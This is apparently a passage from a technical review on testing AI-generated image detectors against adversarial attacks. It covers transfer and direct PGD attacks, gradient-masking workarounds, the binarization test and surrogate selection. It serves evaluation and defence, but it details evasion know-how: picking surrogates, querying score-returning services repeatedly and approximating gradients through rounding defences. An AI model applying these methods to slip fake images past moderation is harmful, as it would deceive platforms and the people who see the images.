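Worst-case robustness may be the wrong standard for some uses. Serrano and colleagues argue that transfer attacks are closest to what real attackers do, because deployed models rarely reveal their parameters and attacks based on many queries are often impractical. On this view, a detector that fails only under white-box attack may never fail in practice. Uesato and colleagues, who otherwise criticize transfer tests, also count ensemble adversarial training and the denoising network as progress against attackers without access to the model.

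The argument is sound if the attacker can't get the detector's weights, can't see its verdicts and can't make many attempts. A platform might meet these conditions by keeping its detector's design secret and using it only to decide which posts human moderators should review. Uploaders then wouldn't see a score or an immediate decision. Many people trying to evade such a system will use whatever public tool they can find, and a set like RAID is a reasonable sample of what such a tool might produce.

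Many detectors don't meet the conditions. Anyone can download an open detector and attack it directly. Musso and colleagues found that when a closed detector uses a public backbone, an attacker may need to know only which one. Commercial services that return a score for every upload let an attacker search for an adversarial example through repeated queries. Query costs deter testers more than attackers, because a tester has to attack many images, while an attacker may have only one fake photograph to spread.

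Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns only whether an image got through. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Attempts on the same detector are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 15%. Arvinte and colleagues give the example of someone flooding a face-tagging system from cloned accounts.

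Even an attacker limited to one attempt can choose the surrogate. The Corvi detector alone, for example, was a better surrogate for the Wang detector than RAID's whole leave-one-out pool. An attacker who correctly guesses the target's design can do more damage than the ready-made set, without access to the target. The relevant test for an operator who relies on the realistic-threat argument is a transfer attack from the surrogates an informed attacker would choose, including copies of any defence the operator has made public.

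## Checking a transfer score with a small white-box attack

A tester who has a detector's weights can attack it directly, but a direct attack can also miss the worst case. When Eddoubi and colleagues directly attacked the Koutlis detector, one of the three CLIP-based surrogates in RAID, at three budgets, the attack succeeded less often as the budget grew. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

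| Budget | Step size | Direct attack (PGD) | Leave-one-out PGD | Leave-one-out CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 98.8 |
| 16/255 | 0.03 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| 32/255 | 0.03 | 91.6 | 98.5 | 99.8 |

With a perfect search, these figures would not fall as the budget grows, because an attacker could reuse the perturbations from 8/255 and reach at least 96.1%. Both leave-one-out attacks did more damage than the direct attack at the two larger budgets, even though they never used the detector's gradients.

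The detector's AUROC under direct attack rises only from 0.03 to 0.07, but the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of an AUROC this low is about 0.005 or less with 1,000 real and 4,000 fake images.

### How ten steps can miss the worst case

Suppose for simplicity that the perturbation is a single number, and that the loss peaks at 0.04 and falls off equally on both sides. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), steps of 0.01 raise the perturbation to 0.031, where clipping holds it, 0.009 short of the peak. With a budget of 32/255, steps of 0.03 take it to 0.03, then past the peak to 0.06, then back to 0.03, and so on. The tenth step ends at 0.06, 0.02 past the peak. The larger budget therefore ends with a lower loss, even though the loss was higher when the attack passed through 0.03.

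RAID's algorithm could fail in this way because it returns the image from the last step rather than the best one it found. Eddoubi and colleagues also chose the step sizes and number of steps based on average success in transfer attacks. They report no tuning for direct attacks, which may need more, smaller steps. The change in step size can explain only the first drop in the table, since the step size was 0.03 at both larger budgets.

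Carlini and colleagues write that direct attacks on common image classifiers at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps when each step is one brightness level (about 0.004). RAID's larger step is nearly eight levels. In the one-number example, steps of 0.004 would reach the peak and stay close to it.

### Gradient masking

A direct attack can also fail because the target's gradients are useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that a defence causes gradient masking if it lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone designed the defence, and they describe three kinds:

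- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence randomizes the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times.

Rounding is one example of how masking can mislead a tester. Suppose a detector first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never updates the image. The detector therefore appears perfectly robust to the direct attack. But raising a pixel value by 16 changes its rounded value in 16 cases out of 17, so most of a ready-made perturbation at 16/255 still passes through the rounding.

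Athalye and colleagues attack such a defence by rounding as usual on the forward pass and pretending on the backward pass that the rounding step does nothing. If g is the rounding step and g(x) is close to x, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradients over many random choices. For very long computations, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where the defence leaves the outputs of h unchanged, and then searches over z without differentiating through the long computation.

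They tried these methods on nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under attack, six of those seven had an accuracy of 9% or less when measured without any adversarial training their inventors had combined with them, and the seventh had 55%. One of the six, a method for detecting adversarial inputs, had 5%.

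The Koutlis detector doesn't fit this description. Its gradients were good enough for a ten-step attack to reverse its ranking almost completely, and perturbations computed from them transferred well to the other two CLIP-based detectors. The direct attack more likely did worse because its search was poorly tuned.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for any evaluation. The table shows whether each of the five signs appears in the direct attack on the Koutlis detector.

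| What should happen | What the RAID results show |
|---|---|
| A larger budget does at least as much damage | It does less damage at each larger budget |
| The direct attack does at least as much damage as a transfer attack | It does less at 16/255 and 32/255 |
| Many steps do at least as much damage as one | Not reported |
| Random noise finds no failures that the attack misses | Noise does far less damage on average over the seven detectors, with no separate figure for Koutlis |
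| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | Not reported |
| Doubling the steps makes no difference | Reported only for transfer attacks, and for tripling |

Two of the five signs of masking appear in a detector whose gradients work, so the signs can raise a false alarm. They can also miss real masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs can't be conclusive because they don't cover every case, and they focus mainly on defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and point out that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy every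 item.

The check with unlimited changes needs adjusting for a detector scored by AUROC. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image, real or fake, into the same flat grey, which makes all the scores equal and the AUROC 0.5. A direct attack that leaves the AUROC above 0.5 at that budget is therefore faulty, whatever the detector.

### Faults in the attack code

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures caused by the target's loss surface from failures in the attack's own optimization. It reports that many attacks return the last image they reached, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. The versions of PGD in the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial attacks had this fault. The paper's indicator for it is 1 when the last image fails but an earlier one succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Keeping the most damaging image from the whole run fixes the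 fault.

A transfer set built with AutoAttack can have a related fault, because AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when counting failures of the attacked model. But if an attack on a robust surrogate succeeds on only half of the images, the other half of the transfer set is clean, and a new detector will seem to withstand those images. The fault matters most for adversarially trained surrogates.

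### Planting an adversarial example

The warning signs are passive, in that the tester runs the attack and looks for oddities. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on a model built to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a general procedure called the binarization test. It modifies the model under study so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds one. For each test image, it works as follows:

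1. Draw 999 random points well within the budget around the image, and one point at a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε.
2. Run all these points and the image itself through every layer of the model except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the corner point in one class and everything else in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
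4. Rescale the new layer to match the range of the original's raw scores, and shift its decision boundary until it almost touches the corner point, so that few other points will do.
5. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the image, and record whether it crosses the boundary.
6. Try 400 random changes as well, and record whether any of them crosses it.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. If the random changes succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy and the score means little.

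Of thirteen published defences that were later broken, eleven had original evaluations that failed the test. One attack scored 0.04, finding the planted weakness in only 4% of cases, because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to about 1%.

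In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, the random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack pushed images away from the model's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this second error, because its modified model makes no mistakes on unattacked images.

An attack that fails the test can still prove that a defence is vulnerable. Four of the improved attacks that later broke these defences also scored below 0.95, so a better attack might have found even more failures.

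The procedure works unchanged on a detector like Ojha's, which puts a linear classifier on top of CLIP. Cavia's detector averages the scores of many patches, so it would need a modified version. A system with a separate component for catching tampered inputs needs two tests. The planted point must avoid triggering that component in the first test and must trigger it in the second. An attack that ignores the component might pass the first test but should fail the second. Zimmermann and colleagues found such an attack in one paper, where it scored 0.26 and 0.63. Their replacement scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

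This test can't make a fixed transfer set more credible. The images stay the same no matter which last layer the tester trains, so they could cross the new decision boundary only by luck.

### A combined procedure

Transfer tests and direct attacks fail for different reasons, so a tester with the weights should run both. The following order puts the cheap and informative steps first:

1. Choose the budget and threshold before testing. The threshold might be the one at which the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean real images.
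2. Score the clean images, then the same images with random noise.
3. Score transfer sets from several surrogate families and attack algorithms.
4. For each image, keep the worst result from any set.
5. Attack the detector directly on 200 randomly chosen images, with 100 steps on its raw score, and keep the best point of each run.
6. If the detector still looks robust, check the attack before believing the result.

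RAID's three splits provide three algorithms for step 3, but only one pool of surrogates. Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate as similar to the target as possible and training it on the same data. If the target has a defence, they suggest using the undefended version as a surrogate. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained surrogate and attacking several surrogates at once. For a detector built on DINO, the tester could train another linear classifier on the same public backbone. The surrogate's gradients may be usable even if the detector masks its own.

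Step 4 matters because different attacks can fool the detector on different images. If one attack succeeds on the first two of four images and another succeeds on the last two, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but no image withstands both. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the same comparison image by image to diagnose problems. If a transfer attack succeeds on an image where the direct attack fails, that image can help locate the fault.

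The table gives the cost at a single budget, counting a gradient step as three passes.

| Test | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Random noise, one pattern per image | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| RAID's three splits | 3 × 24,000 | 72,000 |
| Direct attack on 200 images | 200 × 100 × 3 | 60,000 |
| Total | | 180,000 |

The direct attack therefore takes fewer passes than a single RAID split at all three budgets, which is also 72,000 images. RAID's own attack took 70 minutes per detector, so the direct attack should take about two minutes on an A100 if that time covered all three budgets, or about six if it covered only one. At a similar speed, the missing direct attacks on the nine detectors outside RAID's pool would take less than an hour in total.

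### Reading the result

Suppose the direct attack fools the detector on all 200 images. If the detector's true accuracy under this attack were p, the chance of it getting every image wrong would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so with 95% confidence, robust accuracy is below about 1.5%. This limit also applies to worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could only lower the accuracy further. If the sample has 100 real and 100 fake images, the limit for each class alone is about 3%.

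If 50 of the 200 images survive, the measured accuracy is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 31%. Only the upper end bounds worst-case accuracy, which could be zero. The sample is also too small to rank detectors with similar scores, since accuracies of 25% and 30% under this attack differ by about one standard error.

| Transfer sets | Direct attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | Detector fails | It is not robust at this budget |
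| Detector passes | Detector fails | It is not robust, and the transfer sets missed the weakness |
| Detector fails | Detector passes | It is not robust, and the direct attack is faulty |
| Detector passes | Detector passes | Undecided until the direct attack passes its own checks |

The first two results need no further checks, because even a badly tuned attack that breaks the detector has broken it.

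In the third case, the tester can restart the direct attack from the transferred image instead of the original. If the attack keeps its best point, it will do at least as much damage as the transfer attack did. The first run should still start from the original image, because the tester finds the fault by comparing that run with the transfer attack.

The fourth case takes the most work. The tester should double the number of steps and try several random starting points; Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten has worked well in the past. Attack success should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% once the budget is large enough. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is worth running on the images that survive, and 20 images at 5,000 queries each take 100,000 passes. The binarization test on 50 images takes about 85,000 more, mostly to compute features for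 the random points. A fragile detector rarely reaches this case, so most testers would never need to run these checks.

Passing every test shows only that a detector withstood the attacks tried, so the report should list each attack with its step size, number of steps and starting points.

### Choosing surrogates by similarity

Choosing surrogates in step 3 still takes judgement. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a more systematic method for organizations that must estimate their exposure to transfer attacks before releasing a model. Cox and Bunzel argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, so the tester should pick some that closely resemble the target and some that don't.

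They measure resemblance by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same images through two networks and, for each network, makes a table of how similar its internal outputs are for every pair of images. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. The result runs from 0 to 1 and works much like a correlation coefficient.

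Cox and Bunzel suggest classing a surrogate as similar if its CKA is about 0.55 or more, and as dissimilar if it is about 0.35 or less. They chose these values because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. They recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A regression then estimates risk from the attack results.

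The proposal has not been tested. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment and don't specify the regression. They rely on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which examined whether similarity scores can predict how well attacks transfer between convolutional image classifiers. That study also found that attacks were more likely to transfer to larger or more complex networks, so similarity isn't the only factor.

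CKA is the same in both directions, but transfer isn't. In RAID's results, the ASR between the Corvi detector and the ConvNeXt version of DRCT was 90.8% one way and 7.7% the other. A prediction based only on CKA would be the same for both attacks, so it must be wrong by at least 41 points for one of them. A regression that also included the target's size or the length of its gradient might do better. Checking this would take little work, because Eddoubi and colleagues have already published the success rates for all 42 ordered pairs of different detectors in the pool, and researchers would only need to compute 21 CKA scores.

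The method also needs the target's internal outputs. A tester who can record those usually has the weights too and can run the direct attack. An outside tester can't compute CKA for a closed service. Cox and Bunzel intend it for developers, who could still use it to estimate the danger from attackers without access. They also hope to develop a measure that uses only a network's architecture, which would suit outside testers better if the vendor disclosed the design.

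### When the weights are unavailable

An outside tester can do the first four steps of the procedure but not the direct attack. The tester should state this next to the score, since a reader may otherwise mistake a good transfer result for a full evaluation. The report should also include the service's name, the test date, the budget, the surrogates and the threshold, because the vendor can change the model at any time.

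Comparing each image's verdict before and after the attack is much more informative than comparing two averages. The tester should report how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, separately for real and fake images. Testing a clean, a noisy and an attacked copy of each of 50 fakes takes 150 uploads, and adding a second surrogate family takes another 50. If the service catches all 50 attacked fakes, up to about 6% of similar attacked fakes could still get past it, and the result puts no limit on how often an attack made for that service could succeed.

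The vendor can run the 200-image attack in minutes without releasing the detector's weights. A customer can ask for the result and the attack's settings. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, which counts against an objection the vendor might raise, that attackers don't know how the detector works.

HIVE caught 22 of the 50 attacked fakes, so a fair report would say that its worst-case detection rate on these images is at most 44% at a threshold of 0.5 and the budget used. It would add that Eddoubi and colleagues report neither a noise control nor a direct attack for HIVE, so we don't know how much of the drop came from the computed perturbation or how far a better attack could lower the rate.
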